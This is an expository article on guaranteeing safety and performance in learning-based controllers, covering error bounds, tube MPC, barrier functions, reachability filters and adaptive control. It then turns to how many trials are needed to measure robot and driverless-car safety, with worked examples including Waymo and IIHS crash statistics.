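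The true θ is 1, so the best speed is 1.41. The controller starts at 1.00, which is safe even if θ is only 0.5, and later sets the speed from the lower end of a confidence interval for θ. Saligrama requires the interval to contain θ throughout all 5,000 attempts, with at most a one in 25 million chance of failure. The interval is therefore so wide that the speed typically stays at 1.00 for about the first 15 attempts. After 100 stops, it has typically reached about 1.27. The regret grows no faster than √(T·log T), whereas a vehicle that stayed at 1.00 would lose 0.41 per attempt, or about 2,070 in all.

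Certainty equivalence, which is efficient without safety limits, fails badly here. If the controller sets the speed from its best estimate of θ, the vehicle hits the wall whenever that estimate is too high, which happens half the time. More data make the collisions gentler but no less likely. The chance of at least one collision in the first 11 attempts is 82%.

### Slow learning and forbidden learning

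In the braking example, safety only slows learning down. The controller drives more slowly than it needs to at first, but with more attempts it gets arbitrarily close to the best speed. In the headroom example, the sample complexity is infinite, because no number of rounds will give the controller enough evidence to use full power.

A learning curve may not show the difference, because both controllers can operate cautiously for a long time. The test is whether the total evidence a controller can collect while staying safe under every plausible model grows without limit. Saligrama shows how to calculate an upper bound on this total for some linear systems. If the total stays bounded as the risk limit tightens, some of the loss is unavoidable. If it keeps growing, the controller may still fail, either because no single safe policy can rule out all the alternative models or because no safe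 route leads to the better way of operating. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* relies on proofs and simulations and doesn't estimate how many real machines have this problem.

An engineer can speed up slow learning with more data or a better algorithm. When the safety limits make learning impossible, no algorithm can fix the problem, so the engineer has to change the machine, the sensors, the test conditions or the risk limit.

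### What makes learning possible again

A different sensor may be enough. Suppose it measures the remaining headroom directly, again with a noise of 1. One round at full power lowers a worn device's headroom from 2 to 1 and leaves a healthy device's at 2. This difference persists, so every later reading adds half a nat, even at zero power. Waiting therefore helps with this sensor, and about 28 readings provide the 13.8 nats.

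Headroom that recovers also solves the problem. If the device regains 0.1 units per round, the controller can keep giving it gentle commands. By Saligrama's formula, it can then collect 1 + 0.05t nats in t rounds, so it reaches the 13.8 it needs after about 256 rounds and has almost three quarters of the run left for full power. If the device regains only 0.01 units per round, the controller collects only 6 nats in 1,000 rounds, and the run has to be several times longer.

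A test rig with extra cooling would let the operator run the device at full power without using up its headroom. Each round would provide half a nat of information, so about 28 rounds would be enough. The operator has to test the same device, though, because another unit of the same model may have a different amount of wear.

The operator can also accept more risk. With a 1% chance of overheating a worn device, the two-round test would recognise a healthy one in 18% of runs and raise the average reward on it to about 183. With a 10% chance, it would recognise a healthy device in 55% of runs and raise the average reward to about 554. Such risks might be reasonable for a cheap motor, but hardly for a reactor. Saligrama's theorem also doesn't cover rules that limit the total amount of violation instead of its probability. In a related and simpler problem, such a rule allows nearly optimal learning.

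Limited evidence can still rule out some alternatives. Saligrama simulates a system with eight components, one of which is drifting towards its limit. The controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds, and must then protect every component it has not cleared. Protecting more components reduces the system's output. The chance of wrongly clearing the faulty component is at most one in a million. On average, 3.6 components remained under protection, and the controller identified the faulty one exactly in only 11% of runs. Even so, output over 1,000 rounds averaged 39% of the maximum, compared with 16% for a controller that protected all eight.

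## How can performance be guaranteed while the model is still wrong?

A car travelling at 20 metres per second has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. The engineer's best estimate of a is 8 metres per second squared, which gives 25 metres. If the test data only guarantee a deceleration of at least 6, the controller has to start braking 33.3 metres before the obstacle, and the car will stop 8.3 metres short of it if the estimate was right. If more tests raise the guaranteed deceleration to 7.5, the braking distance falls to 26.7 metres, which recovers 6.7 of the 8.3 metres without any change to the brakes.

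Most guarantees for controllers with learned models follow the same recipe:

1. Bound the difference between the learned model and the true system.
2. Design a controller that meets the requirement for every system within that bound.
3. Tighten the bound as data arrive, and redesign the controller.

Dean and colleagues' Coarse-ID control applies the first two steps to linear systems. Other designs use the bound to guarantee a limit on the state, the average cost or the distance from a planned path.

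### Where the error bound comes from

For a linear model, the simplest bound is a limit on the size of the errors in its matrices. Schoellig and colleagues describe how to convert this into a limit on a single disturbance. If Â and B̂ are the estimated matrices, the true system is

x(k+1) = Â·x(k) + B̂·u(k) + w̃(k), with w̃ = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + w.

As long as x, u and w stay within known limits, so does w̃. Take the scalar system from earlier sections, with a known to lie within 0.1 of 1.2 and the effect of the input known exactly. If the state must stay between −2 and 2 and the noise never exceeds 0.1, then w̃ is at most 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Using this bound for every state is cautious, because at x = 0 the model error disappears and only the noise of 0.1 remains.

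For nonlinear systems, engineers often use a Gaussian process, which gives an error band μ(x) ± c·σ(x), where μ is the predicted mean, σ is the standard deviation and c is a chosen multiple. *Learning-Based Safety-Stability-Driven Control for Safety-Critical Systems under Model Uncertainties* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the band's confidence as 95.5% for c = 2 and 99.7% for c = 3.

Those percentages apply to one state at a time, but a controller passes through many states, and the band must hold at all of them. That is less likely, just as a controller that is 99.9% safe at each step has a less than 99.9% chance of completing a long trial without a breach.

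A uniform bound holds at all states at once. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive one of the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x) + η(x).

The first term accounts for missing data. In it, B is an assumed limit on the complexity of f, as measured by the kernel, which is the rule the Gaussian process uses to relate the values of f at different states. σ̃(x) is large where there are few measurements. The second term, η(x), accounts for measurement noise. To make this term hold at all states at once, Teutsch and colleagues apply a probability inequality at every point of a fine grid, then use the smoothness of the kernel to extend the result to the states between grid points.

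Most earlier bounds require noise whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution. The new result also covers sub-exponential noise, which produces large errors more often. Some distributions that describe wind power forecast errors are sub-exponential.

The paper tests the error bounds on the system x(k+1) = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where the controller must learn f. The next state must be at least 0.05x, and the input must lie between −2.05 and 2.05. The controller subtracts the error bound from the predicted next state and looks for an allowed input that keeps the result at or above 0.05x. With one of the new bounds, after 1,000 measurements with sub-exponential noise, the controller could find such an input at 71.6% of the test states. With an older bound, by Chowdhury and Gopalan, it could not find one at any of them. More data does not tighten every bound, and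 another of the new ones, which discards outlying measurements, became more conservative as data accumulated and left no feasible state after the first 50 measurements.

The test itself accounts for part of the remaining 28.4%. The true f is exp(−x²)·sin(10x), and near x = −0.16 the strongest permitted input meets the limit with only 0.004 to spare. A controller that allowed for any realistic error would find no safe input there.

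### Planning inside tightened limits

Robust predictive control plans with the estimated model and leaves a margin for its error. In the version Brunke and colleagues describe, a second controller continually pushes the system back towards the plan, so the true state stays within a fixed distance of the planned one. They call this region around the plan a tube.

In the scalar example, let e be the deviation from the plan and let the second controller add −0.8e to the planned input. The deviation then follows

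e(k+1) = (1.2 − 0.8)·e(k) + w̃(k).

Since w̃ is at most 0.3, a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The true limit on the state is 2, so the plan has to stay within 1.5. The corrections can use up to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the input. If the actuator's limit is 1, this leaves 0.6 for the plan. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Bound on the error in a | Largest w̃ | Largest deviation | State limit for the plan | Input limit for the plan |
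|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 0.87 |

The margin in the last row comes from the noise, so no amount of data can remove it. At the other extreme, an error bound of 0.4 would allow a deviation of 1.5, and correcting it could take an input of 1.2, which is more than the actuator can supply. No other feedback gain brings the required input below 1. The controller then has no valid plan, even though the true system may be easy to control.

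Tightened limits guarantee that the system satisfies its hard constraints if each plan also ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, a safe ten-step plan could lead to a state with no safe eleventh step. Schoellig and colleagues report that such regions are often difficult to construct for Gaussian-process models, so engineers resort to sampling, backup controllers or soft constraints, usually with weaker guarantees.

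Another difficulty is that Gaussian processes only predict one step ahead. To plan further, the controller has to feed each uncertain prediction back into the uncertain model, and no simple formula gives the exact distribution that results. Common methods approximate it, and some ignore the correlation between errors at successive steps. If a plan is calculated to satisfy its limits with 95% probability, the true probability may therefore be somewhat different. Carrying forward a set of possible states instead of a distribution avoids this approximation, but the sets are often too large to be useful.

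### Slowing down near a limit

A method that needs less computation checks only how fast the system is approaching a limit. A control barrier function h(x) measures the remaining margin, which is positive inside the limit and zero at it. The controller may only choose inputs for which h changes at a rate of at least −αh, where α is a positive constant. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

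Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 degrees, so that h = 100 − T, and let α be 0.1 per second. At 90 degrees, the temperature may rise by at most 1 degree per second. Suppose also that the learned model predicts the rate of heating with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees per second. If the controller allows for two standard deviations, it can plan a rise of at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 degrees per second. At 96 degrees the permitted rise is zero, so that is the hottest the controller can plan to hold the reactor. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 degrees per second raises this maximum to 99 degrees.

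Zheng and colleagues use an error term of this kind in a controller for a car that follows other vehicles. A second constraint makes the tracking error shrink quickly, and at each step the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find an input that meets both constraints. The main attraction of barrier functions is that such problems are fast to solve. Finding a valid barrier function is much harder, and the region it certifies is usually smaller than the true safe region.

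The method fails when the actuator is too weak. At 100 degrees, the reactor's controller has to plan for cooling of 0.4 degrees per second. If the plant can only cool at 0.3, no input satisfies the constraint above 99 degrees. Zheng and colleagues let the controller relax either constraint, with a penalty weight of 10³⁰ for safety and 10²⁰ for tracking, so the optimisation always has a solution and the controller relaxes the tracking constraint first. But if no available input is safe, that solution breaks the safety constraint and the guarantee no longer applies. Their proof also needs a uniform error band, which the 95.5% and 99.7% figures do not provide.

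### Computing the safe states in advance

Reachability analysis finds the states from which the controller can keep the system within its limits even under the worst disturbance in the assumed range. In the braking problem, for example, if full thrust slows a descending drone at 5 metres per second squared, give or take 1.5, a drone falling at 2 metres per second needs up to 0.57 metres to stop, so any lower height is unsafe at that speed.

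*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) does this calculation numerically for a real quadrotor. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller acts to keep the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling while the disturbance acts to push it toward them. Solving the game produces a table with a safety value and a safest action for each state. A safety filter lets a learning algorithm fly the quadrotor without restriction while the value is positive, and applies the safest action once the value falls to zero.

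In the first experiment, the learning algorithm started with all its parameters at zero, so it let the quadrotor drop. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. It stepped in repeatedly for about 40 seconds before the algorithm could make the quadrotor climb. After a minute, the quadrotor was roughly following its target heights, and it never crashed. The filter did slow learning, because the algorithm got no information about the effects of its own commands while the filter was in control.

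The second experiment updated the model during flight. The quadrotor started with a cautious error bound of 1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. After 10 seconds of data, a Gaussian process replaced this bound with a 95% band, but the new safe region was too large. Fisac and colleagues had included a second test for this case. After each measurement, the filter recalculates the probability that the true disturbance lies within the band, and it also intervenes when this probability falls too low. These interventions kept the quadrotor away from the ground until 20 seconds of data produced a better model, with a safe region between the first two in size.

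They then pointed a fan at a lighter quadrotor, which disturbed it more as it flew lower. Without the second test, the aircraft hit the ground several times, even though its error bound of 2 metres per second squared had been ample before. With the test, it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the disturbed air. The test only checks the model's reliability at the current state, so this result is experimental evidence rather than part of the proof.

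The main obstacle to wider use is computation. Recalculating the safe region took about two seconds for a model with only two states, height and vertical speed. A grid with 100 points per state has 10,000 points for two states and a trillion for six. Fisac and colleagues could use the small model because a separate onboard controller kept the quadrotor level.

A predictive safety filter avoids the grid. Before it accepts a proposed input, it searches for a backup plan that would still bring the system to a small region already known to be safe. If none exists, it makes the smallest change to the input that allows one. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this moves the computation from design to operation. For nonlinear systems, the filter must solve a difficult optimisation problem at every time step, before the next input is due.

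### A guaranteed average cost

A controller can stay within its limits and still perform poorly. Lyapunov functions can provide a guarantee on the cost itself. Like stored energy, a Lyapunov function V(x) is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the system settles at the target.

Random noise sometimes pushes V up, so for noisy systems the condition is on V's average change. Suppose that at each step V falls on average by at least the cost of that step minus a constant c. Then the long-run average cost is at most c, by a theorem that Schoellig and colleagues cite. If costs averaged more than c, V would keep falling on average until it was negative, which is impossible.

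The scalar system shows how to use this. Let the noise have variance 1, let the controller be u = −0.8x, and suppose only that a lies between 1.1 and 1.3. Each step costs x² + u² = 1.64x². The loop multiplies the state by at most 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, so for V = p·x² the average change in V is at most

0.25p·x² + p − p·x² = −0.75p·x² + p.

With p = 1.64/0.75 = 2.19, V falls by at least the cost of the step minus 2.19, so the average cost is at most 2.19 for every a in the range. If a is actually 1.2, the cost is 1.95, and the guaranteed cost is 12% too high. Narrowing the range to 1.19–1.21 reduces the guaranteed cost to 1.97, which is 1% above the true cost. If the range extended to 1.8, the loop might not shrink the state, and there would be no finite guarantee.

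Lyapunov functions are easy to find for linear systems and much harder to find for nonlinear ones. Software such as FOSSIL trains a neural network to serve as the function, then formally verifies that it is valid. If the learned model is itself a network, the proof usually needs a limit on how sharply its output can change with its input. The standard limit is the product of each layer's largest possible amplification, so five layers that can each double a signal give a limit of 32, even if the network never amplifies a signal by nearly that much. Training methods that restrict each layer's amplification keep this limit low.

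A stable system can still break a limit on its way to the target. Fisac and colleagues note that other work at the time on safe exploration with Gaussian processes proved stability around a target but did not consider limits on the state.

### Cancelling the error during operation

All these designs leave the model error in place and allow for it. An adaptive controller instead tries to estimate the error and cancel it while the system runs. This can recover performance lost to a fixed margin, but Brunke and colleagues warn that adaptive controllers tend to overfit the latest observations and may never find the true parameters.

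Fast adaptation is also dangerous when the design leaves out a delay. Suppose that a constant unknown force acts on a machine, and after each step the controller corrects its estimate of the force by 80% of the remaining error. A fifth of the error is left after one step and a twenty-fifth after two. Now let the sensors and actuators add a delay of two steps. The error follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − 0.8·e(k−2),

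which oscillates with growing amplitude. Correcting only 30% of the error each time would be slower but stable. The X-15 crash of 1967 may also have involved an unstable adaptive loop.

L1 adaptive control separates fast estimation from fast action. Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, combine it with a learned model as follows:

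1. A planner produces a path using the known part of the model.
2. A tracking controller steers the system towards that path.
3. A predictor runs alongside the real system, and the difference between its output and the measured state drives a fast estimate of whatever force the model leaves out.
4. A low-pass filter removes rapid changes from this estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from its input.

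Before the flight, the designer can calculate a maximum distance ρ that the system will never exceed from its planned path. The calculation needs limits on the size of the unknown force and on how quickly it changes. A filter that lets through faster changes reduces ρ but makes the control loop more sensitive to delays. Learning reduces ρ without this drawback, because a Gaussian process predicts much of the force and the adaptive part only has to cancel the rest.

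Gahlawat and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying through a field of obstacles to a point 20 metres away. Without learning, the safety margin ρ was 0.6 metres, and the quadrotor had to take a detour, which made the flight last about 27 seconds. With 25 data points, ρ fell to 0.35 metres and the flight time to 16 seconds. With 100 points, ρ fell to 0.1 metres and the flight time to 14 seconds. The planner used the original model in all three flights, so the time saved came from the smaller safety margin. After learning, the researchers could also slow down the filter and the adaptation, which made the loop more robust.

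The paper's description of safety as independent of the quality of learning is true only of the original 0.6-metre margin. The smaller margins hold with at least 90% probability, provided the kernel is right. If it is wrong, a planner that relies on a margin of 0.1 metres may steer the quadrotor into an obstacle. The simulation also used data points spread over the whole range of states, so it did not test whether the quadrotor could collect them safely.

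The theorem also requires the unknown force to act where an input can oppose it directly. In this model, the inputs change the quadrotor's rotation and its acceleration along the axis of its rotors. A gust from the side acts on neither, so the controller cannot cancel it directly and the theorem does not cover it.

### Do the guarantees only move the risk?

These methods arguably move the risk from the controller into the assumptions rather than removing it. Brunke and colleagues accept that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. If there is a 5% chance that the kernel is wrong, for example, an engineer with a 99.9% guarantee can count on only about 95% overall.

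The assumptions can be weaker than they look, because Fisac and colleagues prove that their bound on the model's error doesn't have to hold everywhere. Each state has a safety value, which falls to zero at the safety limit. If the bound is correct at every state that has one particular value, somewhere between zero and the quadrotor's present value, the safe controller can keep the quadrotor's value from falling below that level, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

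A stated assumption can also be tested. In the fan experiment, the quadrotor could detect the unfamiliar force because it had an explicit error band to compare its measurements with. A controller without guarantees also depends on its training conditions, but nobody has written down which forces it can tolerate, so it has no stated limit to check measurements against.

This reply is convincing for assumptions that the system can test in time, but some assumptions cannot be tested with the available data. For example, measurements taken 10 centimetres apart do not rule out a narrow pocket of turbulence between them; only the assumed kernel and complexity limit B do. Teutsch and colleagues name both assumptions as weaknesses that their bound shares with other methods of this type.

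Even a testable assumption may fail too suddenly for the controller to recover. The fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, which left room to turn back. But suppose the car from the opening example starts to brake 26.7 metres before the obstacle and meets ice halfway. It is still travelling at 14 metres per second with 13 metres left, and if the ice allows a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop. The controller can detect at once that the guaranteed deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared was wrong, but by then no input will prevent the collision.

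## How many trials does it take to measure performance?

A proof covers only the disturbances its assumptions allow. Trials don't need those assumptions, because the real system responds to everything that acts on it, including forces nobody modelled. But trials test only the conditions they are run in, and chance affects their results. A controller that succeeds in 12 of 20 trials could have a true success rate of 40% or 75%.

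### What 61 successes in 100 trials show

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes.

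Suppose every episode succeeds independently with the same probability p. The share of successes in N episodes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), and in about 95% of experiments it is within 1.96 standard deviations of p. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of p for which the observed share would be that close. The observed share of 61% is about 1.96 standard deviations above p if p is 51.2%, where the standard deviation is 5.0 points, and about 1.96 below p if p is 70%, where it is 4.6 points. The interval therefore runs from about 51% to 70%.

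The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. With very few trials, even a perfect record is weak evidence of a high success rate. The humanoid that scored from all five of its test positions could still have a true success rate of 55%, because a robot with that rate would score five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

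The interval is reasonable if the 61% describes only these ten tasks, but it is too narrow if the 61% describes household and industrial work in general, because the benchmark samples only ten tasks. In the extreme case, a robot that always succeeded at six tasks and always failed at four would score 60 out of 100, but the repeats would add no information. The evidence would be six successes in ten, which gives an interval from 31% to 83%.

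Many published success rates can't be checked in this way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found a trial count in only 70. The definition of success varies too. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. In a third, the controller determines when it has reached the goal, and the researchers measure the error at that moment.

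### Telling two controllers apart

Comparing two controllers takes more trials than measuring one, because both results contain chance. Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 70%, and each controller gets n trials. The difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of √((0.24 + 0.21)/n). Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For this the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations, so

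n ≈ 2.8² × 0.45/0.1² ≈ 353.

A slightly more exact formula gives 356 trials per controller, or 712 in all. At two minutes per trial, including the time to put the objects back, comparing two controllers on one task takes almost 24 hours.

Research groups rarely run this many trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number in robot manipulation at 10 to 60. If two systems had true success rates of 60% and 70%, an evaluator who ran 60 trials of each would detect the difference only about one time in five.

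### Stopping early and giving partial credit

An evaluator using an ordinary significance test can't safely save trials by stopping as soon as one controller is clearly ahead, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Someone who applies a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, will wrongly declare a difference between equally good controllers about 14% of the time.

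Sequential tests are built for repeated looks. Snyder and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Start with an evidence score X = 1.
2. Run the old controller and the new one once each, and give each run a score between 0 and 1. Call the scores r₀ and r₁.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀). The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the evaluator sets it before the run, using only earlier results.
4. If X reaches 20, stop and conclude that the new controller is better. Otherwise repeat, up to a fixed limit.

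If the new controller is no better, the multiplier in step 3 averages at most 1, so the average of X can't rise above its starting value of 1, no matter when the evaluator stops. X therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1 if the evaluator stopped there. So the chance of a false conclusion is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks X.

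The test needs fewer runs when the gap between the two controllers' success rates is larger. With the best fixed ξ, it takes about 9 pairs of runs to show that a controller that succeeds 90% of the time is better than one that succeeds 30% of the time. For 70% against 60%, it takes about 270 pairs. Sequential testing therefore saves the most runs when the gap is larger than the evaluator planned for.

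Scoring each run on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than as a success or failure, can reduce the number of trials further. A robot that completes nine tenths of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but graded scores distinguish them immediately. Snyder and colleagues applied their test to recorded runs from an earlier study, which had compared a pretrained robot policy with policies trained from scratch on a single task. Each task had six to eight equally weighted levels of progress. The hardware plan was fixed at 500 runs, with 50 per policy on each of five tasks. The best sequential test of success or failure needed 376 runs, while sequential tests of graded scores needed 260 to 286, about 45% fewer than planned. On one simulated task, separating pieces of fruit, the comparison took 18 runs per policy with graded scores and 77 with success or failure.

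The saving on hardware depends on the plan of 50 runs, which Snyder and colleagues describe as arbitrary. It depends little on their algorithm, since the 260 comes from an older sequential method and the 286 from theirs. Their method did better on continuous scores. It ranked four policies from a public robot benchmark in 1,419 runs, while the older method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them. On one hardware task and one simulated task, no method reached a conclusion within the limit.

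Graded scores also measure something different from the success rate. A controller that always gets 90% of the way and never finishes would score higher than one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. For a robot that stacks shelves, the first controller may be closer to a useful product. For a landing aircraft, the last tenth is what matters, so an evaluator should give it more weight or count only complete successes.

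### Independent trials

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and come from the same conditions. Snyder and colleagues say their method relies "crucially" on this assumption. Robot tests can easily violate it because motors warm up, grippers wear, daylight moves across the table, and an operator who resets objects by hand tends to put them in similar places.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials in five sessions of 20, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the success rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the simple formula gives, so the 100 trials are about as informative as 34 independent ones. The interval around 61% would widen from about 10 points on each side to about 16. Adding sessions narrows the interval much more than adding trials to the same sessions. When an evaluator compares two controllers, alternating them in random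 order keeps a slow drift from favouring one.

The assumption also rules out changing the controller during the test. If an engineer fixes a fault after trial 40 and keeps counting, the first 40 trials tested a different controller from the later ones.

### When no failures occur

A controller for a car or an aircraft should fail so rarely that most tests contain no failures at all. Such a test still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N·log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

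p ≈ 3/N.

After N failure-free trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to 4.7/N and the requirement to about 4,700 trials. If two fail, the requirement rises to about 6,300.

A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once per 10,000 trials would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 74% of the time.

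*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have a 91% chance of at least one death over that distance, and so of failing the test. If the fleet's death rate matched that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

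Aviation has a far stricter target for its most critical functions, commonly less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year. They noted that if the only evidence is t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about 50%. Regulators therefore also need other evidence, such as proofs, design reviews and experience with similar systems. Simulation can concentrate on dangerous situations, but then the simulator's accuracy has to be established too.

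### What driverless cars have shown so far

Robotaxis have now driven the distance that seemed so far off in 2016. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September, Waymo (2026) reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

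Chance is no longer the main source of uncertainty in the injury figures. The rates imply that Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. A count of 180 has a margin of error of about 15%, so the reduction is between 80% and 85% if chance is the only source of error. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reported reduction of 95% implies three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

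Waymo's distance almost matches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't complete their test. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes for comparison, and it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) is an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excluded motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

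Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that difference barely includes zero.

The study found no fatal crashes, but this is very weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate in the study's data, 50 million miles would lead to 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet with that same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

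### Which crashes count?

The hardest part of the comparison is deciding which crashes to include. Driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report even real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the incidents.

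Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on this judgement, because counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The researchers checked their coding against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable and 16% of those they had not. Adding 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes to the count would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. A fair amount of misjudgement would therefore change the estimated size of the benefit but not the conclusion.

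Waymo takes the opposite approach and adjusts the figures for human drivers upwards, assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Counting crashes in which an airbag goes off involves less guesswork, and Waymo finds 82% fewer of these with no adjustment.

The two crash rates being compared must also use the same unit. Per million miles, the United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crash rate is based on the number of its vehicles that crashed, so comparing it with 1.9 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

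### The differences between cities

The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. The table gives crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and for people.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's figures to June 2026 | Difference | Police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues, to December 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 against 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 against 4.63 | −76% |
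| San Francisco | 0.67 against 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 against 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 against 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 against 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 against 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 against 3.48 | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 against 6.44 | −87% | – | – |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the result neither supports nor contradicts Waymo's later figure.

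Streetsblog (2026) suggests that Waymo's small advantage in San Francisco may only reflect inconsistent police reporting. The study's data support this, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's police records leave out many minor collisions. Phoenix also has a lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 compared with $1,000 in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers (0.31 against 1.27).

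Waymo's 90% also depends heavily on how well it weights human crash rates by neighbourhood. Its human rate for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study. Adjusting for unreported crashes would account for a factor of about 1.5, which matches the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles but leaves a factor of about 3.6 in San Francisco. Much of that probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and dense neighbourhoods tend to have more crashes, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's weighting better matches the conditions its cars drive in.

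### Is the average driver the right standard?

Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In a headline, Streetsblog calls the human bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. Waymo replies that the comparison measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The company also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its fleet had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features.

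That answers the objection about old cars but not the one about bad drivers. As a rough calculation, if leaving out impaired and careless drivers cut the human injury rate in half, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. So although the average driver is a weak standard, Waymo would also beat a considerably stricter one.

Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries, because they have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and these were less likely to injure anyone. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

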